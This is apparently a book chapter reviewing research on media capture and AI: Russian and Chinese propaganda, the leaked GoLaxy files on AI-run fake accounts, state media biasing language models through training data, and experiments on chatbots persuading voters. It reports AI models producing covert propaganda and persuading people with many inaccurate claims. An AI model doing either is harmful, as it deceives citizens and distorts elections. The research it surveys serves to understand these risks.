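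Few Russians had firm opinions about Unity in 1999, but Ukrainians in 2014 had strong opinions about Russia, which had just annexed Crimea and was backing separatists in the east. Russian analog television signals crossed the border, and terrain blocked them in some settlements but not in their neighbors. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, compared these settlements in the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, using precinct results and their own voter survey.

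They estimate that Russian television substantially increased the average vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. Their survey suggests that it did so by changing attitudes, not just by getting existing supporters to the polls. The channels had their largest effect on people who already leaned toward Russia. They had little effect on people with strong pro-Western views, and pushed some of them further away.

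Trust in Russia's Channel One also varied by ethnicity and region. Szostek (2014), in *The limitations of Russian propaganda in Ukraine*, reported that 30% of people across Ukraine trusted the channel, compared with 66% of the country's ethnic Russians and 62% of people in the east.

The net effect of a biased channel therefore depends on who is watching. Suppose a channel gains 5 points among people who lean its way and loses 3 among everyone else (the numbers are made up). It gains 1.8 points overall if 60% of the audience leans its way, but loses 0.6 if only 30% does. Peisakhin and Rozenas found a net gain partly because the border area had long supported pro-Russian candidates. A popular incumbent can expect more from propaganda than an unpopular one, and in either case propaganda is likely to leave the country more divided.

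### Giving Russians a free subscription

By 2016 TV Rain, which the journalist Natalya Sindeyeva had founded in 2010, was the only independent television channel with news coverage left in Russia. By the end of 2013 it had an average audience of almost 10 million. In early 2014 the government used a controversy over a TV Rain poll about the wartime siege of Leningrad to make cable companies drop the channel. Parliament then banned advertising on paid cable and satellite channels, which many observers thought was meant to cut TV Rain's income. In October the channel had to leave its studios on short notice and continued broadcasting from a private apartment. By the end of the year it had about 60,000 viewers.

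The government had made TV Rain hard to reach without banning it. The channel was left with a website that charged about $7.60 a month, roughly 2% of average income in the regions. That paywall let Enikolopov and colleagues run two field experiments before the September 2016 parliamentary election by giving randomly chosen Russians free access.

The city experiment covered 42 cities of 100,000 to 500,000 people, excluding places with a record of extreme electoral fraud. In 15 cities chosen at random, everyone could watch free for a month, and advertisements on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, promoted the offer. Five other cities got free access without the advertisements, but this had no effect. The remaining 22 were the comparison group.

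On average the campaign had no significant effect on votes for the ruling party, United Russia. In districts where the party had been weak, its vote fell, and where it had been strong, its vote rose. The estimated effect, in votes per 100 registered voters, is

−14.29 + 0.88 × (United Russia's votes per 100 registered voters in 2011)

The campaign reduced the party's vote by about 5.5 votes per 100 in a district where 10% of registered voters had supported the party in 2011, and increased it by about 7.7 per 100 in a district where 25% had.

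In the telephone experiment, interviewers asked 1,211 people in 12 of the comparison cities how they planned to vote, then offered two out of three a free subscription as a thank-you gift. After the election, 483 of them agreed to a second interview. About 14% of those who received the offer had started watching.

The offer's effect depended on whether people used social media for news. Among those who did not, it reduced the probability of voting for United Russia by 25 percentage points, regardless of how they had planned to vote. Among those who did, it made people who had planned to vote for United Russia about one-third more likely to turn out and vote for it. It made those who had not planned to vote for the party somewhat less likely to do so, but that effect was not statistically significant.

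The researchers offer several explanations for the backlash. Social media users can look up a rebuttal as soon as they hear criticism of a party they like, and can talk to others who share their views. They may also see the opposition's enthusiasm and worry that their side could lose.

These numbers are too large to take literally. If 14% of people started watching and all of them deserted United Russia, its vote could fall by at most 14 points, not 25. The city results have the same problem. The campaign raised page views by 11% in places where about 1.1% of residents visited the site each day, or roughly one extra daily visitor per 800 people. Even if different people visited on different days, that could hardly shift the vote by several percentage points.

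Some people may have watched without admitting it, and the advertisements may have had their own effect, since the average VKontakte user saw the banner six times. Chance probably exaggerated the estimates too. *Polarize and Rule* (Enikolopov 2025), the experiments' entry in a public trial registry, gives 16 to 17 points as the smallest effects that the telephone experiment could reliably detect within each group of news consumers. In a sample that small, only large estimates are statistically significant. The team also registered the experiments more than eight years after running them, so the entry is not evidence that the split by social media use was planned in advance.

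The direction of the results is more credible than their size, because both experiments found mobilization among government supporters and the Ukrainian study found a similar division. A later experiment, conducted during the 2018 presidential election, complicates these findings. Rochlitz, Schoors and Zakharov (2023), in *Can Authoritarian Propaganda Compete with the Opposition on Social Media?*, interviewed Russians by telephone and advertised either a pro-regime or an anti-regime YouTube video to randomly chosen respondents. The anti-regime video reduced Putin's vote by 9 points, but the pro-regime video had no effect.

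So criticism can work online, at least as a single pointed video rather than a month's subscription. The failure of the pro-regime video matters more for judging AI. Russians had already heard plenty of praise for Putin, and one more video of it had no effect. A Russian-linked site has since used AI to write articles, but articles that cost nothing to write make little difference if another message doesn't affect the audience.

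### Why the government left some media alone

Putin's government took over broadcasting soon after 2000 but let information circulate elsewhere for more than a decade. After large protests against fraud in the 2011 parliamentary election, Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, and according to Gehlbach, Lokot and Shirikov (2022), the state then extended its control, especially online. The editors of two leading news sites, Gazeta.ru and Lenta.ru, had lost their jobs by 2014, and the editorial team of RBC, a business news group with its own cable channel, lost theirs in 2016.

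The government may have tolerated small outlets because it gained from them. The TV Rain experiments suggest that a critical channel on the internet can rouse the government's own supporters. On cable, the channel would also have reached people who did not use social media for news, and criticism turned those people against the ruling party. Taking the channel off cable but leaving its website alone fits these findings, although nobody has shown that officials reasoned this way.

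*Segment and rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026) gives a different reason. In its model, a regime decides how hard it is to get around its censorship, and each citizen decides whether to make the effort. If it is easy, opponents do it and supporters don't bother. Supporters hear only state propaganda and comply. Opponents would never believe the propaganda, but they do believe independent reporters, so they comply when those reporters report something good about the regime. Full censorship would leave opponents with nothing they trust, and fewer people would comply overall.

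This arrangement has two weaknesses. One is that audiences can leave television, and as Russians did, controlling it became less valuable. Re: Russia, an analysis site, cites polls in which 87% of Russians named television as a main source of news in the mid-2010s, but only 63–65% did by 2020–2021. Over the same period, the share naming blogs and social media rose from 13% to 21–23%. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, who worked on the NTV study, said in a lecture reported in The Moscow Times (Cordell, 2020) that the arrival of mobile internet also lowers approval of governments, and does so more where the state controls traditional media.

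The other weakness is that the regime gains from leaving independent reporters free only if they have good news at least some of the time. If they have only bad news, opponents will not comply. One can infer from Heo and Zerbini's model, though they do not make this claim about Russia, that a damaging war would remove the regime's reason to tolerate independent reporters.

### The closures of 2022

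Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Within a week the authorities had blocked the websites of TV Rain and the radio station Echo of Moscow, and both stopped broadcasting. On March 4 parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to spread "false information" about the armed forces, which in practice meant information that contradicted the Defense Ministry. A separate offense covered "discrediting" the armed forces. The government also blocked Facebook and Twitter. Almost every remaining independent outlet closed or moved abroad.

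The change makes sense in terms of cost. NTV had a single owner with debts, but a war has hundreds of thousands of witnesses, including soldiers, their families and anyone with a phone near the front, and no government can bribe them all. A government has to bribe everyone it wants to keep silent, but it spends money on a threat only when someone ignores it and has to be punished. Threats therefore become much cheaper than bribes when the number of people who know something damaging rises suddenly.

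Guriev and Treisman's model, in which force is a last resort, supports the view that manipulation is a stage that breaks down under stress. It also implies that open force should have made Putin look weak. But in polls by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, his approval rose from 71% in February 2022 to 83% in March. The polls are weak evidence, since some respondents were surely afraid to answer honestly and many people rally to a leader at the start of a war. Still, they fit the rival view, in which repression and propaganda strengthen each other, at least as well as they fit the model.

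By 2022 the state had controlled national television for two decades, and Russians who relied on it had heard only the official account of the war. This control had made the repression safer for the government. It suggests that manipulation can be most dangerous to a country that still holds real elections in its early years, when it looks mild. Voters could have punished Unity's successors for a war or a slump if they had kept a channel like NTV, but by the time the government needed open force, they no longer had a way to remove it.

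Even force has not completely silenced the critics. CEPA, a Washington think tank, counts more than 100 Russian independent media projects in exile. Traffic to their websites has fallen to between a quarter and a third of its level before 2022, but their traffic on Telegram and YouTube has grown four- to sixfold, surging at each major political event.

In 2026 the government began blocking Telegram as well. Early figures in Goble (2026), *Moscow’s Blocking of Telegram Costing Pro-Kremlin Media More It is Opposition Outlets*, show that pro-Kremlin channels lost more of their audience than opposition channels, probably because opposition readers had more practice getting around blocks. State media depended on the same platform as the government's critics, so blocking it also reduced the government's own reach.

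## China: from paid commentators to language models

China has largely avoided the problem Russia faced when it blocked Telegram. It keeps out most foreign social networks and makes its own internet companies delete what the government does not want people to read.

China shows what each tool of information control looks like at full scale, but its experience does not predict what will happen in democracies. The Communist Party cannot lose national office in an election, so it manipulates information mainly to prevent protest. An elected incumbent usually cannot delete criticism and has to win votes from people who can still read it.

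### Comments by government employees

Chinese internet users call the government's undercover commentators the "50-cent party", after a rumor that the state pays them half a yuan (about $0.08) for each post. Their posts were long hard to study, because a good fake looks like an ordinary comment. In December 2014, a blogger released two years of email from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southeastern China. Employees across the local government had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 posts from the emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017).

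Over 99% of the posts came from more than 200 government bodies, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and a court. The researchers found no evidence of automation or payment per post, and commenting was probably part of the employees' jobs.

Journalists and scholars had believed that these commentators argued with the government's critics. To check, King and colleagues sorted the leaked posts into five categories. They did the same for posts by people other users had accused of being commentators, and for posts from suspected government accounts in 100 randomly chosen counties.

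| Type of post | By people accused of being commentators | Leaked from Zhanggong | From suspected accounts in 100 counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taunting foreign countries | 29% | Almost none | 4% |
| Arguing for the government or against its critics | 36% | Almost none | 4% |
| Uncontroversial praise or suggestions | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Factual reporting | 8% | About 6% | 18% |
| Cheerleading for China, its heroes and its history | 5% | 80% | 64% |

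Users had been accusing people who argued, while the real commentators avoided arguments.

The figures for the 100 counties depend on correctly identifying commentators' accounts. The researchers looked for accounts that interacted with a county government's page and had ten or fewer followers, as many of the leaked accounts did. They posed as ordinary users and asked the account holders, in a friendly way, whether they had experience of online commenting. Among those who replied, 59% of the suspected commentators said yes, compared with 57% of known commentators from the leak and 19% of ordinary users.

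The posts came in bursts, often around events that might lead to street protests. After riots in the Xinjiang region in 2013, the Zhanggong office sent an alert at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues conclude that the posts are meant to distract, since arguing with critics prolongs a discussion and changing the subject can end it. In their account, the government tolerates many complaints, which help it judge local officials, but acts against posts that could start a protest.

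An elected incumbent who showed the same tolerance would risk losing office, because voters can act on a grievance alone, while protesters need to know that others will turn up.

The evidence for distraction as a motive is good but not conclusive. Over 40% of the leaked posts appeared around the Qingming festival, when people honor the dead. The researchers point out that the festival has a history of protest, but officials might also post patriotic messages then out of routine. About half of the posts whose location the emails gave were on government websites, an unlikely place to distract an angry crowd. King and colleagues did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

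### What the comments cost

The study's best-known figure is that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year. The estimate starts from the 30,215 leaked posts made within one year. The leak contained 202 accounts that posted almost nothing but propaganda, and the researchers found 1,031 accounts of this type in the whole district, so they scaled up:

30,215 × 1,031 / 202 ≈ 154,000 posts a year in Zhanggong

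That is about 0.53 posts per internet user. King and colleagues then extrapolated to the surrounding province and from there to the country. The provincial step inflates the result because they estimated the province's posts using about 20 million internet users, then divided by 14.7 million to get its rate. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to China's 618 million internet users gives about 328 million posts. Both national estimates assume that the rest of China resembles Zhanggong.

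Even the higher figure is small next to what ordinary people write. The researchers estimate that 212 million of the posts went to commercial sites that carried some 80 billion posts a year, which is about one in every 380 posts there. Any effect must come more from timing and placement than from volume.

The posts were also cheap. At the rumored rate of 50 Chinese cents each, 448 million posts a year would cost about $36 million. Over a full year, Montesinos's television contracts would have cost about as much in Peru, which had a fiftieth of China's population. If a language model had written every post for free, the saving would have been trivial for the Chinese state. Its advantage over other governments was its control of the platforms, which left its fake accounts up and deleted its critics' posts.

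Exposure also did the government little harm. When an early draft of the study attracted international attention, *Global Times*, a party newspaper, published an editorial defending what officials call "public opinion guidance". King and colleagues interpret it as a tacit admission that the commentators exist. They estimate that 63% of posts about the editorial on Weibo, a large social network, were critical and 30% were supportive. Covert propaganda on this scale could become an election issue in a democracy, but Chinese voters had no way to punish anyone for it.

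### Friction, and whether people want the blocked news

Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, discusses the commentators as part of a wider account of censorship in her book *Censored* (2018). She distinguishes fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people for what they write or read. Friction means making information slower or more expensive to reach, for example by blocking a website that people can still open with a paid tool. Flooding means burying information under other material.

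Threats and obvious deletions can anger people and draw attention to what the government is hiding, so Roberts argues that they work better against a few journalists and activists than against the general public. Friction and flooding work on everyone else because most people will not spend much time or money on political news and may not notice that anything is missing.

If friction works because people don't care enough to get around it, removing the friction should change little.

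Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. They gave randomly chosen students 18 months of free access to tools for getting past China's internet blocks. For four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news, including with quizzes worth about $2.50 each that required a visit to the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

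Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news. Likewise, free access to TV Rain in the Russian cities had no effect unless advertisements promoted it. But after the payments stopped, the encouraged students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on major foreign news sites than students with access alone. By the end of the experiment, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month of their own money to keep their access.

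Reading the news also changed their minds. Across Chen and Yang's measures of knowledge, beliefs and behavior, the median student ranked at the 47th percentile without the treatment and at the 56th with both access and encouragement. The students became more pessimistic about the economy and more skeptical of the government, and more of them planned to attend graduate school abroad.

The students told others what they had learned, but the effect on those people was small. Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model and found that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the uncensored internet.

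Students at Beijing universities are probably more curious about foreign news than most citizens, so demand elsewhere may be even lower. The result suggests that weak measures may be enough for an elected incumbent, who may benefit from making an independent outlet slightly harder to find even without the power to ban it. But the damage also seems reversible, since four months of small payments created a lasting habit. The American Economic Association quotes Yang's advice to people who want to weaken censorship: "We need to tell people where to look."

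AI makes flooding cheaper but does little to create friction, which usually requires some control over networks, platforms or search results.

### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to a cache of Chinese files. He pasted parts of them into a language model to find out what they were, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. They were 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Vanderbilt published the archive that September.

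Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson wrote in an essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), that China's earlier online operations probably had limited impact, but that AI had begun a new era in which propaganda slips unnoticed into everyday conversation. The files support only part of this conclusion.

The leaked GoLaxy documents provide the best evidence on surveillance. *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports an analysis of the Taiwan material by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. GoLaxy had profiles of 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. One weekly report covered 634,448 items of online content shortly before Taiwan's January 2024 elections. One project was meant to sort public figures into hardliners,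 friends, swing figures and neutrals, and then link them to divisive campaigns.

The evidence on propaganda comes mostly from GoLaxy's own sales pitches. In a speech to leaders of the Academy, GoLaxy describes GoPro, a "smart propaganda" system built by a team of about 50 people. The company claims the system finds influential accounts, helps write replies and posts them automatically through hundreds of realistic fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. One feature rewords a single draft into several versions with the same meaning. GoLaxy says security and military intelligence agencies already use some of this technology.

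The speech treats Hong Kong's 2020 national security law as recent, so it probably predates ChatGPT. The files therefore do not show how well such a system works with current models. The company has since adopted DeepSeek, a much more capable Chinese model.

GoLaxy also had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since the speech ends with a request for support. Even so, the speech is modest about results. It claims "a certain political effect", but the phrase refers to government departments that used the system, not to the people it was meant to persuade. It calls the work only a first step and admits that building up fake accounts abroad takes a lot of money and technical effort because foreign platforms police them strictly. GoLaxy now denies having built a bot network. After reporters contacted the company, it removed references to its national security work from its website.

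Nobody has measured whether any of this persuaded anyone. The New York Times could not establish from the files whether GoLaxy ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. The company used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policy, but public opposition still forced the government to abandon the policy. In Taiwan, the party Beijing opposed kept the presidency in 2024 but came out weaker, and either outcome could have happened without GoLaxy. Former US officials said they had seen no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

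The operation that researchers can see is small, and Doublethink Lab traced only four accounts to GoLaxy with confidence. Even the hundreds of accounts that GoLaxy claimed are fewer than the 1,031 that King and colleagues found in a single Chinese district, where employees ran them by hand. The difference is mostly due to the platform. Weibo had no reason to remove the government's accounts, whereas GoLaxy tried to escape detection by giving each cluster of accounts its own device, with foreign phone numbers and disguised internet addresses. Each new account therefore added costs that free AI-generated text did not reduce.

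The same applies to the wider industry described in *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026). In 2016 the central government made official bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to online criticism. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices now buy software to monitor what people say about them, and many companies sell systems for managing commentators. Most of these systems still depend on human workers. The three main features of one company's "smart" commenting system are monitoring the staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance.

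Ohlberg expects generative AI to help Chinese operations most abroad, where they lack staff who write foreign languages well. An elected incumbent addressing its own voters doesn't have this shortage, so AI helps it less. But an incumbent that depends on platforms it doesn't control shares GoLaxy's other problem, because fake accounts are cheap only when a platform tolerates them or fails to find them.

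### How state media gets into chatbots

A government can also influence what people read without running fake accounts. Language models learn from web pages, and if a government controls a country's newspapers and deletes criticism, pages in that country's language will contain more praise of the government than they otherwise would. A model trained on those pages may then describe the government more favorably, even if its developer is a foreign company that has never dealt with that government.

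In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this mechanism in six studies, five on China and a sixth on 37 other countries.

**State text in the training data.** The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on central government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for matching wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train language models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long sequences of words with the state articles, 12 times as many as with a similar-sized set of Chinese Wikipedia pages. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the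 text had spread to other sites.

AI companies don't disclose everything their models train on, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorized phrases from Chinese state media. The researchers gave the models the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of those outlets. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. They had therefore very probably trained on state text.

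**Adding state text to a model.** The third study is the only one that changed a model's training and observed the result. The researchers used Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents, which were either scripted news, unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled media, or ordinary web pages.

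After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about Chinese politics more favorably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two types of text also made the answers more favorable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was, but the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

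This shows that state text can cause more favorable answers, but not how much it affects a commercial model, because the state text came last in training here and models tend to be influenced more by what they train on last.

The fourth study put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which language had been used for each. They judged the answer to the question in Chinese more favorable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, no better than chance.

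The researchers then repeated the test with an AI model as the judge. The Chinese version was more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The rate was higher for the larger model from each company, so scale alone did not remove the problem.

The fifth study found the same pattern with questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. It also found that half of Chinese-speaking users' political requests to ChatGPT were for text such as school essays and work documents, while 30% sought information or opinions. A slanted answer can therefore reach people other than the user.

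The fourth and fifth studies changed only the language of the question, so language caused the difference in the answers. They do not prove that state media caused it, because people who write in Chinese may be more positive about China than people who write in English. The third study partly supports this explanation, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama's answers more favorable. But the state influences ordinary pages too, because censors have removed some of the criticism.

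The percentages also don't measure how large the slant is. A chatbot whose Chinese answers were always very slightly warmer than its English ones would score 100%. Experiments on chatbot conversations address the effect on readers more directly.

The main tests ran between late 2023 and early 2025, on models that are now old. Waight and colleagues have repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with newer models on a companion website. AI companies could shrink the gap between languages, for instance by translating every question into English before answering it, but the state text that causes the gap would remain in the training data.

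### What this means for a democracy with captured media

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so each country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in both English and the national language, and compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

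In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable to the government than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, the two were about the same, or the national-language answers were slightly less favorable. The result held when the researchers compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and when they used other measures of media freedom. It is still a correlation, and the case for a causal interpretation depends on the Chinese studies.

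The sample includes several countries with elections and heavy government influence over the media, among them Hungary, Serbia, Georgia, Türkiye and India. The 2024 index rated press freedom in Hungary "problematic", the middle of its five categories. It rated Serbia and Georgia one category lower, "difficult", and put Türkiye and India in the lowest, "very serious". If these countries follow the general trend, the slant should be larger in Turkish than in Hungarian. The study is better evidence for the trend than for any one country, because it used only about 134 questions per country, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way.

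Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence language models most when it produces a large amount of text, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. A captured media system in a small country can meet all of these conditions if its outlets coordinate their messages. Such a system is weaker than China's in one respect, because independent outlets can still publish criticism that models learn from.

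That advantage shrinks if the independent outlets put their work behind paywalls, because state-funded media can afford to give theirs away. Suppose, hypothetically, that captured and independent outlets each publish 50 political articles a day. If all the captured outlets' articles are free and 60% of the independent ones are behind a paywall, independent outlets supply only 20 of the 70 free articles, or 29%, and the incumbent gains ground without silencing anyone.

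For an incumbent that has already captured the media, this influence costs nothing extra. It pays the outlets to reach their own audiences, and AI companies then carry the text to people who may never watch the captured channels. Users have no reason to connect a chatbot's answer with the government. Discovery would also do the government little harm, because there is no secret contract with the AI company to expose. A government that wanted the same result by pressing AI companies directly, as in the United States, would have to deal with people who could refuse or make the pressure public. Direct control can have a strong effect, however. DeepSeek's R1 gave answers more favorable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions that Waight and colleagues tried.

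The researchers think that the influence so far has been unintentional. Now that it is documented, governments have a reason to seek it deliberately, and AI makes the text very cheap to produce. But AI companies filter their training data and remove duplicates, so publishing a million machine-written articles would not guarantee the same effect. Chinese state text had the advantage that thousands of other websites had copied it, which is harder to buy.

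The mechanism is also slow. It favors a government that has controlled the media for years over one that took office recently, and it does little to contain a week-old scandal, especially if the chatbot can search current news. Its effects could outlast the government that benefits from it. After an incumbent loses an election and control of the newspapers, the articles remain online, and future models may still learn from them.

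## What AI persuasion achieves and costs in experiments

Nobody has measured whether GoLaxy's system changed anyone's mind, but researchers have tested other kinds of AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people. Many people change their answers after a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and running the conversation costs a few cents. Finding people willing to talk to the chatbot costs far more, and AI has done little to reduce that cost.

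### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like a Washington news site, but its journalists did not exist, and a Russian influence operation ran it to spread false stories about Ukraine. Until September 2023 the operators filled the site with articles copied mostly from the American opinion site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, changing little except the name of the source. On September 20 they began using one of OpenAI's language models to rewrite other outlets' articles. The published text sometimes contained traces of the model's instructions, including a note that the article favored Republicans and Trump.

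In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) measured what changed when the site switched to AI. They collected the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. This comparison leaves out a two-month lull just before the switch, because including it would have exaggerated the gain. The site also covered a wider range of topics, probably because the model could give any story the slant the operators wanted, so they no longer had to find articles that already had it.

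To compare quality, the team showed 880 Americans articles from a set of 20 about the war in Ukraine, half published before the switch and half after. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones persuaded slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

People at partisan outlets had written the older articles, so the model roughly matched human propagandists. Wack and colleagues do not know what the operation spent, and copying articles was already almost free, so the savings are unclear. The operators may also have changed other things in the same month.

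Earlier operations needed far more people. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which targeted the 2016 US election, had a team of 400 that published almost 1,000 items a week at its busiest, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 660 articles a week. But the agency's staff also ran 470 pages, accounts and groups, which reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, while DC Weekly's articles mostly served to make the site look genuine. The site's best-known false story, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread because tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

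Interviews from other countries also support the view that AI makes text cheap to produce while attention stays scarce. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. AI helped propagandists translate messages and reword them so that platforms would not detect the copies, but whether anyone saw or liked the result still depended on the social setting. Many Indian creators made their use of AI obvious because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

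### Conversations with a chatbot

Like a canvasser, a chatbot can answer a person's objections, which an article cannot do. But a campaign using a chatbot does not have to pay someone to hold each conversation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers chose, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and opinions moved 9.4 points further toward the model's position than in a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation.

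The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions. They used an automated fact-checker, which they validated against professionals, to rate 466,769 claims the models made.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 | Accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Newer GPT-4o: 62% of claims accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
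| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | Accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Accuracy rose among models with otherwise identical training |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the model information about the person it was talking to made it only 0.4 points more persuasive, contrary to the common fear that AI will find each voter's weak spot. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two studies disagree about conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, while Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no clear gain from interaction.

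The number of checkable claims mattered most. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

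The second model in the table uses tens of thousands of earlier conversations to rate at least a dozen possible replies and choose the one most likely to persuade. Choosing replies this way made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A government that wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need the consent of a leading AI company.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversations with AI change support for candidates in real elections. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. After the conversations, participants said how they would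 vote if the election were held that day.

| Candidate the chatbot supported | Gain in intended votes, compared with a chatbot supporting the rival (points) |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris (US) | 3.1 |
| Donald Trump (US) | 2.2 |
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 8.4 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 |

These figures combine a candidate's gain from a chatbot arguing for them with their loss from one arguing against them. The gains alone were 2.1 points for Harris and 5.0 for Carney. If half the participants already supported each candidate, those gains amount to persuasion rates of about 4% and 10%. NTV's persuasion rate in Russia was roughly 7%, but NTV reached most of the country.

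The American effects may be smaller because voters already knew so much about Trump and Harris. About a third of the initial shift in the US remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Facts mattered in this study too, since Poilievre's gain fell by 6.9 points when the researchers told the model to avoid them, though Carney's did not change significantly.

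These experiments measure what people say rather than how they vote. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Vargiu and Nai worry that such models can spread errors unevenly, because they have more information about some subjects than others. Captured media could worsen that imbalance through training data, as described in the case of China.

### Newer models, skilled opponents and political action

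The models in those experiments are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. The British participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. On political issues, the AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent hours preparing.

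The AI won because it wrote faster. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had practiced against the AI.

AI greatly reduces the labor cost of persuasion. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which costs about £33 at the £140 an hour the researchers paid canvassers, or £2.80 at the £12 an hour they paid ordinary people to argue. Running a chatbot for one political conversation cost about five cents in an American experiment in 2025. But the researchers also paid the people they tried to persuade about £12 an hour, so their attention cost about £2.80 per conversation whether they talked to a person or a chatbot.

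Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. This suggests that an incumbent with a bad record could argue almost as effectively as one with a good record, at least when nobody argues back.

When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

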